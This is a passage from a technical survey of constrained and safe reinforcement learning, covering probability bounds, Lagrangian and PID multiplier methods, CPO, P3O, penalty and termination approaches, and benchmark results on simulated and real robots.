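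A budget of δ on E[N] therefore enforces the chance constraint, and dynamic programming works again. The algorithm searches for the lowest Lagrange multiplier λ, the penalty for an unsafe step, at which the risks of the best policy add up to at most δ. Root-finding usually takes 10 to 30 rounds.

Another option is to give each step its own fixed limit on the probability of violation, with the limits adding up to at most δ. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) notes that choosing the best limits makes the general problem intractable. Ono and colleagues limit only the total, so the policy can take more risk at the steps where risk is most useful.

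They measured how cautious the result was on a path-planning problem with 50 steps and five obstacles, using 10,000 simulated runs for each limit.

| Limit on violation probability | Runs with a violation | Sum of step risks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.05% | 8.70% |
| 1% | 0.81% | 0.95% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

The union bound accounts only for the difference between the last two columns. The rest comes from the search for λ and from using deterministic policies. That part was large in a simulated Mars landing, where the lander had to touch down at a site from which its rover could visit scientific targets with little driving. The map had four million possible positions. Under a 1% limit, the expected drive was 637.8 metres. Under a 0.1% limit, the lander aimed for a different, safer site, and the expected drive rose to 644.8 metres. The risk fell to 0.016%, far below the limit, because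 no value of λ produced a policy with a risk of exactly 0.1%. Like the two-route robot, the lander could have used the rest of its allowed risk by choosing between two policies at random.

Ono and colleagues call their method's conservatism very low, while Schmid and colleagues say that Boole's inequality is known to be conservative, especially over long horizons. Both can be right, because the gap between the bound and the true probability varies. The bound is close if violations at different steps are independent and rare. For two steps with a risk of 0.05 each, the risks sum to 0.1 and the true probability is 0.0975. Over a thousand steps with a risk of 0.001 each, however, the sum is 1 but the true probability is about 0.63. The gap is larger still when one accident causes many unsafe steps, as in the two-route robot example. The bound is still useful in learning, and *Safe Policies for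 Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) uses an equivalent limit so that standard gradient methods apply.

### Markov's inequality and the price of caution

The union bound covers visits to unsafe states. For a limit on total cost, Markov's inequality does the same job. Take any threshold b above 0. If an episode's cost C is at least b, then C/b is at least 1, and otherwise C/b is still at least 0 because costs are never negative. Averaging over episodes gives

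P(C > b) ≤ P(C ≥ b) ≤ E[C] / b

so an expected-cost budget of δb is enough to guarantee P(C > b) ≤ δ. The union bound is the special case in which C counts unsafe steps and b is 1.

In the two-route robot example, the fast route has a mean cost of 1 and a slide lasts five steps. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, a δ of 0.1 gives the following results.

| Constraint used | Condition on p | Largest p | Expected return | Actual violation probability |
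|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint itself | 0.2p ≤ 0.1 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Union bound over unsafe steps | p ≤ 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.02 |
| Markov's inequality, total cost above 2 | p ≤ 0.1 × 2 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 0.04 |

The union bound loses a factor of five because it counts every step of a slide. If the slide ended the trip, as an error state does for Geibel and Wysotzki, each bad trip would count once and the bound would allow p = 0.5. Markov's inequality loses a factor of 2.5 because a bad trip costs 5, while the threshold is only 2. The robot's cost is always 0 or 5, so the trips that cost more than 2 are the same ones that cost at least 5. With b = 5, the budget becomes 0.5 and the full return of 8 is available. A designer who knows how costs are distributed can therefore avoid some of the loss.

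Markov's inequality works less well for the bumpy route, whose cost of 1 never breaks a limit of 2. The robot could take this route on every trip, but the inequality with b = 2 restricts the mean cost to 0.2. That allows the bumpy route on only one trip in five and cuts the return from 10 to 6.8. Nemirovski and Shapiro show how to tighten the inequality by adjusting its scale to the distribution of costs, which leads to a limit on conditional value at risk.

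Markov's inequality is especially wasteful when many independent costs add up, because high and low costs then tend to cancel out. de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2017) plan for several agents that share a limited resource, and use Hoeffding's inequality instead. For n independent costs between 0 and m, with total C, it gives

P(C − E[C] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (nm²))

Suppose 100 two-route robots make independent trips, and their total cost may exceed 100 with a probability of at most 0.1. Markov's inequality limits the expected total to 10, so each robot can take the fast route with probability 0.1. With n = 100 and m = 5, the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality equals 0.1 when t is about 53.7. This allows an expected total of 46.3 and raises the probability of taking the fast route to 0.46. The true limit is about 0.79, so much of the allowance is still unused. De Nijs and colleagues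 add an algorithm to recover some of it by relaxing the bound step by step, up to the tolerated violation probability.

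## Deep reinforcement learning with cost budgets, from 2017

The linear programme for a CMDP needs one unknown for every state-action pair. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated humanoid whose state is 102 real numbers, which gives too many pairs to list. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is instead a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs the probabilities of the actions, and the unknowns are the network's weights. A policy gradient method runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, uses them to estimate how a small change in each weight would change the expected return, and moves the weights in the direction that raises it.

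The same episodes also give an estimate of the expected cost. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) uses this estimate to solve a small constrained optimization problem at every update, while Lagrangian methods use it to adjust the weight of a penalty on cost.

### Constrained policy optimization

CPO starts from a formula for the effect of changing the policy. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the expected extra cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy π, compared with following π from the start. For any new policy π′,

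K(π′) = K(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

where K is the expected discounted cost and the average is over the states and actions of π′. The difficulty is that the agent has no episodes from π′ yet. CPO therefore takes the states from the old policy and only the actions from the new one. For a small change of policy the error is small, and Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on it that depends on how much the action probabilities differ on average.

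The update from policy πₖ to the next policy is then:

- maximise the average reward advantage A(s, a),
- subject to K(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d,
- and an average divergence between the new policy and πₖ of at most κ.

The last line defines a trust region, the set of policies close enough to πₖ for the approximation to be useful. The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If πₖ is feasible for this problem, the next policy satisfies

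K(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2κ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This is a guarantee for every policy during training, which earlier methods for neural networks lacked, but it can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a total discounted cost of only 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing.

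Solving the update exactly takes too much computation for a large network. Achiam and colleagues replace the return and the cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. CPO computes the budget's Lagrange multiplier for this simplified problem from scratch at each update, then shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold. If an earlier error has left the policy so far over budget that no step in the trust region can meet the budget, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step to lower the cost.

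For the two-route robot, suppose the trust region limits the change in p, the probability of taking the fast route, to 0.1 per update. Starting from p = 0.2, CPO raises p to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, then stops because another step would exceed the budget of 0.5. The approximation is exact in this example because the robot makes its only decision at the start of the trip.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a zone narrower than the circle. In the other, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. The Lagrangian method they used for comparison usually met the limit eventually, but after about 350 updates, when a four-legged robot learned to run, the cost rose sharply. Starting the Lagrange multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the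 budget but could greatly reduce its return.

### The Lagrangian training loop

Lagrangian training keeps one multiplier λ and changes it gradually. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and compute their average cost, Ĉ.
2. Replace λ with λ + η(Ĉ − d), or with 0 if the result is negative. The learning rate η sets the size of the change.
3. Update the policy by a policy gradient step on reward minus λ times cost.

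The multiplier rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. Any algorithm that can maximise a reward can do the third step, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, adapted the loop to actor-critic methods, which train a policy network (the actor) alongside a network that predicts future reward from each state (the critic). The critic's predictions make the policy gradient less noisy, but they require a total that builds up step by step. Some constraints, such as a limit on the average torque of a robot's motors, do not have this form. Tessler and colleagues therefore train the critic on the discounted penalised reward r − λc to guide the actor, and adjust the multiplier λ using the constraint itself, measured over whole episodes. The critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly and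 the multiplier slowest.

They proved that this process converges to a feasible policy, provided that every local minimum of the discounted cost is feasible. Without this condition, the network could get stuck at an over-budget policy whose cost no small change of weights would lower, and raising λ would not help. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the feasible policy is the best one.

In their main experiment, six simulated robots had to keep average torque below 25% to spare their motors.

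| Robot | Torque, no penalty | Reward, no penalty | Torque, adjusted λ | Reward, adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 94.4 | 24% | 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 3364.1 | 25.2% | 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 2610.7 | 26% | 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 617.1 | 24.3% | 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 2989.5 | 26.7% | 1547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7% | 1313.1 | 15.2% | 1031.5 |

Three of the six ended slightly over the limit. Walker2d is the most striking case, because the agent with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not perform best on this robot. Evidently, a multiplier that rises early in training can lead the network to a poor policy from which it does not recover.

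### Safety Gym

Researchers were testing these methods on different tasks and judging safety in different ways, so OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 as a common benchmark. Its robots are the two-wheeled Car, the four-legged Doggo and Point, which moves on a plane. Each robot can reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a target. The obstacles include forbidden areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Combining the three robots and three tasks with two densities of obstacles gives 18 environments. The layout changes with every episode, so the agent can't memorise a safe path.

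The cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set a budget of 25 on expected cost, so an agent may be unsafe in 2.5% of its steps on average. They combined the Lagrangian loop with each of two standard training algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), both of which limit how much one update can change the policy. The table gives averages over the 18 environments at the end of training, relative to unconstrained PPO. A violation of 0 means the average cost was within the budget.

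| Method | Return | Violation | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO broke the limit in almost every environment, while the Lagrangian versions more or less kept it. This contradicts the 2017 result, although Achiam worked on both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute the violations to CPO's approximation errors and infer that the new environments are harder. They also left out the 2017 version's learned predictor, which added to the cost the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. In the 2017 tests, this addition had offset nearly all of CPO's errors, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to CPO.

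Constraining cost greatly reduced the Lagrangian agents' return. With Doggo, they reached 0% and 5% of the unconstrained return, even though unconstrained agents learned to walk well. A policy that barely moves also meets the budget, so a low violation is informative only alongside the return.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

In Lagrangian training, the cost often swings above and below the budget. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain this with control theory in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses over the budget, so it keeps rising while the cost is too high, even if the cost is falling fast, and peaks just as the cost reaches the budget. Its high value then pushes the cost well below the budget, and the multiplier takes time to fall.

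The two-route robot shows the effect exactly. Its penalised return is 6 + 0.5λ + (4 − λ)p, so a gradient method changes p at a rate proportional to 4 − λ and changes λ at a rate proportional to p − 0.5. If the steps are small, time is nearly continuous:

dp/dt = η(4 − λ)

dλ/dt = a(p − 0.5)

Here η and a are the learning rates. Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

d²p/dt² = −ηa(p − 0.5)

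This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. If training starts at p = 0.7 and λ = 4, p swings between 0.7 and 0.3 forever, and λ lags by a quarter of a cycle. Changing the learning rates alters the speed of the swings but does not stop them. Over a full cycle, p averages 0.5, so the training run meets the budget on average even though half of its policies exceed it. Ray and colleagues measure safety during learning by the average cost over training, and they concede that this measure cannot distinguish such a run from a steady one.

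Neural networks usually have some friction, because return and cost curve as the weights change. Stooke and colleagues add more with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a common device in engineering that, for example, keeps ovens at a set temperature. Let eₖ be the average cost at update k minus the budget. The multiplier becomes

λₖ = a(e₁ + … + eₖ) + b eₖ + c(eₖ − eₖ₋₁)

or 0 if this is negative. The sum is the ordinary Lagrangian rule. The term with b responds to the current excess, so it disappears as soon as the cost reaches the budget. The term with c responds to the latest change and raises the price when the cost is climbing, even before it crosses the limit.

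In the robot's equations, the proportional term adds b dp/dt to the rate of change of λ, which gives

d²p/dt² = −ηa(p − 0.5) − ηb dp/dt

The new term damps the swings, and p now settles at 0.5. The derivative term alone would only slow the swings in this example. Stooke and colleagues find that in general the derivative term acts predictively but can make training unstable. On a task in which Doggo presses buttons under a budget of 200, the ordinary method swung throughout training. The PID version damped the swings and greatly reduced violations, but it requires the designer to choose three coefficients instead of one.

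### The zero-duality-gap theorem and its limits

Lagrangian training relies on the lowest Lagrangian bound equaling the constrained optimum. The difference between these two values is the duality gap, which linear programming guarantees is zero for finitely many states and actions. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that it is also zero for continuous states and actions. The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that some policy is strictly below the budget (Slater's condition), and that the policy may use any distribution of actions in each state.

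The result is not obvious, because return and cost are neither convex nor concave functions of the policy. The proof instead uses V(d), the best return for a budget d. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets, the result is the occupancy measure of some policy. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy's return is the average of the two returns, and its cost is at most the average of the two budgets. V is therefore concave, which together with Slater's condition implies that the duality gap is zero.

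A neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in each state, it can match that policy's occupancy measure to within ε/(1 − γ). A good enough network can therefore make the loss of return as small as desired, but for γ = 0.99 the error in the occupancy measure can be 100 times the error in the action probabilities.

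The theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds. Finding the right multiplier requires finding the best policy for each multiplier tried, and no algorithm is guaranteed to do that with a neural network. The theorem also shows only that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, not that they have the same optimal policies. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) accepts the zero gap but shows that for some problems no weighting of the rewards leads to the optimal policy. The two-route robot is an example. Both routes score equally well at the correct multiplier of 4, so that multiplier may not produce a feasible policy.

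The 2021 paper addresses this by making the multiplier part of the state and continuing to update it after training. Suppose the robot takes the fast route when λ is below 4 and the slow route when it is above. After each trip, it subtracts 0.5 from the trip's cost and adds a tenth of the result to λ. The multiplier then stays near 4, so costs above and below 0.5 must balance out. Over many trips, the mean cost is 0.5 and the mean return is 8. The swings in λ that disrupt training here produce the right mixture of routes, although the budget still holds only on average.

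### Violation during training

An agent can do damage while it learns, even if its training converges. If it trains in the real world, the violations during training may matter more than the final policy.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, studied how small these violations can be when there are finitely many states and the agent does not know the transition probabilities. They measured performance by regret, the total return lost over all episodes compared with the best feasible policy. Earlier algorithms had upper bounds on both regret and total violation that grew with the square root of the number of episodes.

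If the agent starts with a known policy whose cost is strictly below the budget, it can avoid all violations with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues makes optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. It adds a margin to the estimated cost of every action, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action. The agent repeats the known policy until that policy's pessimistic cost is comfortably below the budget. From then on, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

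The two-route robot would begin with the slow route. Suppose it correctly estimates the mean cost of the fast route as 1 but adds a margin of 4, and the margin for the slow route is negligible. The budget of 0.5 then allows p = 0.1. When the fast route's margin has fallen to 1, the budget allows p = 0.25, and p approaches 0.5 from below as the robot gains more experience.

If H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions, n the number of episodes and c₀ the cost of the known policy, the regret grows in proportion to

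H³ √(S³An) / (d − c₀)

apart from logarithmic factors. A safe policy that is only just within the budget is therefore of little use, because halving its slack doubles the bound.

If the agent knows that such a policy exists and what it costs, but not the policy itself, Liu and colleagues use a multiplier with a tightened budget. The tightening starts large and fades over time. The total violation then stays below a constant however long training lasts. This total subtracts the amounts by which policies are under budget from the amounts by which others are over, so cautious episodes can offset dangerous ones. The zero-violation guarantee is stricter because it applies to every policy the agent uses, but it too concerns only expected cost.

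Neural networks have no comparable guarantees, and theoretical work continues on simpler settings. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) bounds regret and constraint violation for tasks that never end by including the accumulated cost in the state.

### Methods and results in 2026

Recent methods for neural networks try to make the price of cost respond sooner. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the Lagrangian loop but add a correction whenever the agent is over budget. If g is the excess and ∇g its gradient with respect to the network's weights, the shortest step back to the budget has a length of about g/‖∇g‖. Constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO) therefore uses the price

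λ + αg / ‖∇g‖²

while g is positive, and λ alone otherwise. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove. Like Stooke's proportional term, the correction disappears when the cost returns to the budget. The difference is that its strength depends on how sensitive the cost is to the weights, so it is gentle where a small step changes the cost a lot.

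Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a later suite that includes both navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym and tasks where walking robots have a speed limit. The budget was 25 throughout. The table shows the return for four of the tasks, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | CSPO | PPO with multiplier | PID multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
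| Ant, speed limit | 3232 (24.5) | 3134 (24.3) | 3190 (25.3) | 3056 (19.6) |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1579 (21.4) | 1639 (28.1) |
| Car, reach goals | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 26.7 (27.4) |
| Point, reach goals | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 22.6 (26.9) |

CSPO met the budget on all nine tasks and usually had the best return among the methods that did. On HalfCheetah, however, its return was 2,008, while the PID multiplier reached 2,798 within the same budget. The PID multiplier did badly on the navigation tasks despite its earlier success in Safety Gym, which suggests that its coefficients need tuning for each kind of task. CSPO was also tuned, with an α of 0.85 for walking and 0.3 for navigation. Belouadah and colleagues warn that the correction relies on an accurate cost gradient, which is hard to estimate when costs are rare.

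*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) computes the multiplier λ directly for the current policy instead of updating it gradually. Minimising the ordinary Lagrangian over λ would make λ jump between 0 and its highest allowed value whenever the cost crossed the budget. Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA) changes the function to be minimised so that λ varies smoothly. It adds λ²/(2β), which discourages high values of λ, and includes a second average of cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. λ rises above 0 once the ordinary average and the weighted one, at λ = 0, add up to more than the budget. If all episodes have the same cost, this happens at half the budget, so the penalty starts well before the agent breaks the limit.

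β has to suit the scale of rewards and costs. Yu and colleagues prove that λ is at most β times the amount by which the sum of the two averages exceeds the budget. If the two-route robot always takes the fast route, both averages are 1 at λ = 0, and with their default β of 0.1, λ is at most 0.1 × (1 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.15. The robot would stay over budget permanently, because λ must reach 4 before it leaves the fast route. The proof that SDLA reaches the constrained optimum therefore assumes a β matched to the optimal λ. In tests with costs in the tens, every tested β of 0.1 or more kept the average cost below 25.

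SDLA's main gain was that it went over budget less often during training. On the Ant task, PPO with an ordinary multiplier was over budget in 38.7% of updates, compared with 6.7% for SDLA. On Walker2d the figures were 41.7% and 13.0%. SDLA's multiplier changed more than ten times as much per update on Ant, so a smoother multiplier does not explain the gain. Part of it comes from penalising before the budget is reached. A simpler variant that also began to penalise at half the budget was over budget in 24.8% of updates on Ant.

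Yu and colleagues also used HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees only first-person camera images. Of the methods compared, only SDLA kept the average cost within the budget in all 18 settings, and it earned more reward than human players in six of them. In the hardest version of one task, Armament Burden, it earned 2.87, while human players earned 9.00.

On some tasks, the choice of method now makes little difference to the final policy. In Yu and colleagues' runs on Ant, the ordinary multiplier ended with a return of 3,206 and an average cost of 22.5, and SDLA with 3,200 and 19.7. The two are nearly interchangeable on Ant if the agent trains in simulation before working in the real world. If it learns on a real robot, the difference in violations during training could determine which method to use.

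## Penalty functions in the reward

The Lagrangian methods of the previous section keep changing the price of cost during training. An older approach, from classical optimisation, turns the constrained problem into a single objective with a penalty term and then maximises that. The simplest version subtracts a fixed price for every unit of cost, R(π) − λK(π), where R is the expected return and K the expected cost. Another version charges only for the excess over the budget d:

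R(π) − w max(0, K(π) − d)

Here w is the weight of the penalty. A fixed penalty on every unit of cost cannot keep the two-route robot at a mixture of its routes, but an excess penalty can, because it applies only to cost above the budget.

### Quadratic and linear penalties

The quadratic penalty squares the excess, which makes the objective smooth and easy to optimise. Let p again be the robot's probability of taking the fast route. With a budget of 0.5 and a weight ρ, the objective for p above 0.5 is

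6 + 4p − (ρ/2)(p − 0.5)²

The slope is 4 − ρ(p − 0.5), which is zero at p = 0.5 + 4/ρ. A weight of 40 therefore gives p = 0.6, and the robot exceeds its budget by a fifth. No finite weight brings p down to 0.5, because the penalty's slope is zero at the budget. A small excess there adds almost no penalty, while the return still rises at a rate of 4. The remaining excess is the optimal Lagrange multiplier divided by ρ, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times the weight.

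A linear penalty on the excess has a kink at the budget. Above the budget, the objective changes at a rate of 4 − w as p increases. If w is more than 4, raising p past 0.5 lowers the objective, so the best choice is exactly p = 0.5.

| Penalty | Weight | Best p | Expected return | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price on all cost | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Fixed price on all cost | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
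| Quadratic, excess only | 40 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 0.6 |
| Quadratic, excess only | 400 | 0.51 | 8.04 | 0.51 |
| Linear, excess only | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Linear, excess only | 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 |

The last row is an exact penalty, one that reproduces the constrained optimum at a finite weight. The general theorem has a short proof. Let π* be the best feasible policy and λ* the optimal multiplier, and suppose that no policy has a Lagrangian above R(π*). This holds when the duality gap is zero and the multiplier is finite. For any policy π that exceeds the budget, and any w above λ*,

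R(π) − w(K(π) − d) < R(π) − λ*(K(π) − d) ≤ R(π*)

Every policy over the budget therefore scores less than π*. Policies within the budget incur no penalty, and π* is the best of them. With several budgets, a weight above the largest multiplier is enough. A designer who knows a policy with slack can use the bound from Slater's condition to choose w. If no policy has slack, an exact penalty may not exist, as in the earlier example of the robot that chooses its speed under a budget of 0.

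The designer must apply the excess penalty to the average cost, not to each trip. A slide costs 5, which is 4.5 over the budget, and it happens on a fifth of the fast trips. Penalizing the excess trip by trip therefore lowers the expected return by 0.2 × 4.5 × w = 0.9w for each fast trip, which has the same effect as a fixed penalty. The robot would always take the fast route if w were below about 4.4 and never take it if w were above that. An excess penalty on the average is therefore not part of the reward in the usual sense, because the agent can only compute it from a whole batch of episodes.

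### Penalized proximal policy optimization

Exact penalties were familiar in control engineering long before they reached deep reinforcement learning. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought them to neural-network policies with an algorithm called P3O. It starts from the update problem of constrained policy optimization (CPO) and moves the cost constraint into the objective:

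A_R(π) − w max(0, A_C(π) + (1 − γ)(K(πₖ) − d))

A_R and A_C are the average reward and cost advantages of the new policy π over the current policy πₖ. The expression inside the maximum is the estimated excess over the budget, multiplied by 1 − γ. When it is negative, the update is an ordinary reward update. P3O therefore needs no separate recovery step like CPO's.

Zhang and colleagues give a proof that this penalty is exact if w is at least the largest multiplier, but w must be strictly larger. For example, at w = 4, the two-route robot scores 8 for every p from 0.5 to 1, so most of its optimal policies break the budget. The proof also assumes that the constrained optimum has the best Lagrangian value of all policies the network can represent. The zero-duality-gap theorem guarantees this for the set of all policies, but it may not hold for the policies a particular network can represent.

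Like CPO, P3O has to use states from the old policy instead of the new one. The worst-case error from this substitution grows in proportion to w, the number of constraints, and the square root of the divergence between the two policies. The theorem requires a large w, which increases this worst-case error. To keep the policies close, P3O borrows clipping from PPO. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, then compares the result with the value it gets when the ratio is kept close to 1. It uses the lower value for reward and the higher one for cost, so that a large policy change cannot look better than it is.

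One version of P3O raises the weight step by step within each update, up to a cap. A simpler version rescales the advantages to a standard range so that a single fixed weight suits different tasks. The main tests used the same kinds of circle and apple-gathering tasks as the 2017 CPO tests. The table shows the return, with the cost in brackets. FOCOPS is another method that uses a multiplier.

| Task and budget | P3O | CPO | PPO with multiplier | FOCOPS |
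|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, circle (50) | 253.9 (46.2) | 214.5 (57.7) | 189.8 (27.7) | 232.1 (34.5) |
| Point, gather (0.5) | 4.57 (0.51) | 3.11 (0.73) | 3.49 (0.48) | 3.14 (0.51) |

On the Ant task, P3O used most of its cost budget, while PPO with a multiplier left nearly half unused, which probably explains part of the difference in return. On the gathering task, the two methods had almost equal costs, but P3O's return was 31% higher. P3O's average cost was slightly over the limit on that task.

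P3O also handled two limits at once. A robot had to cross an area while staying within a cost budget of 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars. When the objective included only one of the costs, the robot met that limit and broke the other. With penalties for both costs, it met both limits even though it began training over the hazard limit, but its return was lower.

Later comparisons are more mixed. On the Hopper task with a speed limit, Belouadah and colleagues measured a return of 1,255 for P3O at a cost of 24.4. This return was about twice that of PPO with a multiplier but well below that of their own method, CSPO.

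### Penalties for reaching an unsafe state

A fixed penalty has a stronger guarantee when the designer tolerates no failures. If the two-route robot must never slide, a penalty of more than 20 per slide is enough, because the fast route then loses more than 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, which is its whole advantage over the slow route. Raising the penalty further changes nothing, since the slow route never incurs it.

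*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for systems without randomness. Some states make failure inevitable without being failures themselves, like the position of a robot that has just driven off a ledge. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. If the time between leaving the kernel and failing has an upper limit, then for any penalty above some finite threshold, every optimal policy stays in the kernel whenever it starts there. These policies also have the highest return of all safe policies.

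The necessary penalty can be large because the agent receives it late. If the agent fails T steps after leaving the kernel, discounting multiplies the penalty by γᵀ. With γ = 0.9 and T = 50, a penalty of 194 is worth only about 1 when the agent leaves the kernel. The rewards that the agent can collect before it fails increase the necessary penalty further.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf that earns more reward while falling than while driving. In their setting, a fall that lasts one unit of time requires a penalty above 4.4. If the fall lasts five units, the formula gives 295. They conclude that designers should penalise the earliest sign that failure has become inevitable. The penalty can be much smaller if it is applied when the robot crosses the ledge instead of when it hits the ground.

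The penalty needed for safety also depends on the rest of the reward. In a simulated satellite task, failure means crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the satellite earns a reward only for reaching its target orbit, any positive penalty for failure makes the solution safe. Designers often add rewards that are easier to earn to speed up learning. A reward for being near the right altitude, whatever the speed, raised the required penalty to 111. Subtracting reward for high speed and thruster use raised it to 136, because safe states then had negative rewards.

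Massiani and colleagues also show that this guarantee does not extend to a positive tolerance, for the same reason that a penalty of 4 does not lead the two-route robot to p = 0.5. A fixed penalty can therefore enforce "never" but not "at most one trip in ten". It is not yet known whether a finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the policy.

Many current algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's actions are, and scale it by a parameter called the temperature. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, show that no finite penalty is exact with this bonus, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. A large enough penalty can still push the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in every viable state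 is also safe, so the designer can train a random policy and then use only its most likely actions.

If the policy is entropy-regularised, the penalty has to grow with the temperature T. Such a policy chooses the better of two actions with odds of exp(g/T), where g is the difference in their values. To limit the worse action to a probability of 0.001, g has to be about 6.9T.

The entropy bonus also helps keep the agent away from danger, because states near a danger offer fewer safe actions and so less entropy. In tests with a pendulum, agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances. A simulated one-legged hopper also became more robust, but it hopped more slowly, and in some high-temperature runs it learned to stand still.

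### Ending the episode as a penalty

A designer can also punish a violation by ending the episode, so the agent loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) presents this as equivalent to the constrained problem, with the same optimal policy. The equivalence depends on the lost reward being large enough to outweigh what the agent gains by risking a violation. Suppose the two-route robot earns nothing on a trip when it slides. The fast route is still worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, against 6 for the slow one, so the robot keeps taking the fast route and slides on a fifth of its trips.

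Adding a constant to the reward solves this. If every completed trip earns an extra 10, the fast route is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16, the same as the slow route. With any larger constant, the robot prefers the slow route. Negative rewards have the opposite effect, because an agent that loses reward at every step gains by ending the episode early.

Ending the episode at the first violation can also prevent learning. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained a four-legged robot called Solo-12 with more than 60 constraint terms on its contacts, joints and gait. An untrained robot always violates some of them, so under strict termination it never earned any reward. CaT, short for Constraints as Terminations, instead ends the future reward with a probability that increases with the violation:

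termination probability = p_max × (violation / largest recent violation)

If the robot violates several constraints, the highest of these probabilities applies. The simulation itself continues, so the robot can learn to recover. In effect, each violation removes a fraction of the reward the robot could still receive, so the penalty scales automatically with the reward. p_max is 1 for knee and body collisions and excessive foot forces, and rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the other constraints.

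The table shows results for walking on flat ground in simulation. The P3O entry is a version adapted to legged robots.

| Method | Reward | Time with excessive joint torque |
|---|---|---|
| Termination at any violation | 0 | – |
| CaT with p_max = 1 for every constraint | 0 | – |
| P3O variant | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

On the real robot, CaT policies crossed stairs, a slope and a high platform in 79.4% of attempts, with excessive torque 0.5% of the time. The robot often would not climb stairs sideways and succeeded in only 42.5% of those attempts. When Chane-Sane and colleagues also made following speed commands a constraint, success on the sideways stairs doubled to 85%, and the average over all obstacles rose to 90.6%. The time with excessive torque rose to 1.7%. The method starts from a limit on the probability of violation, but that limit does not appear in the objective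 that the robot maximises, so neither version lets the designer set a tolerated violation rate directly. The parameter p_max affects the rate only indirectly.

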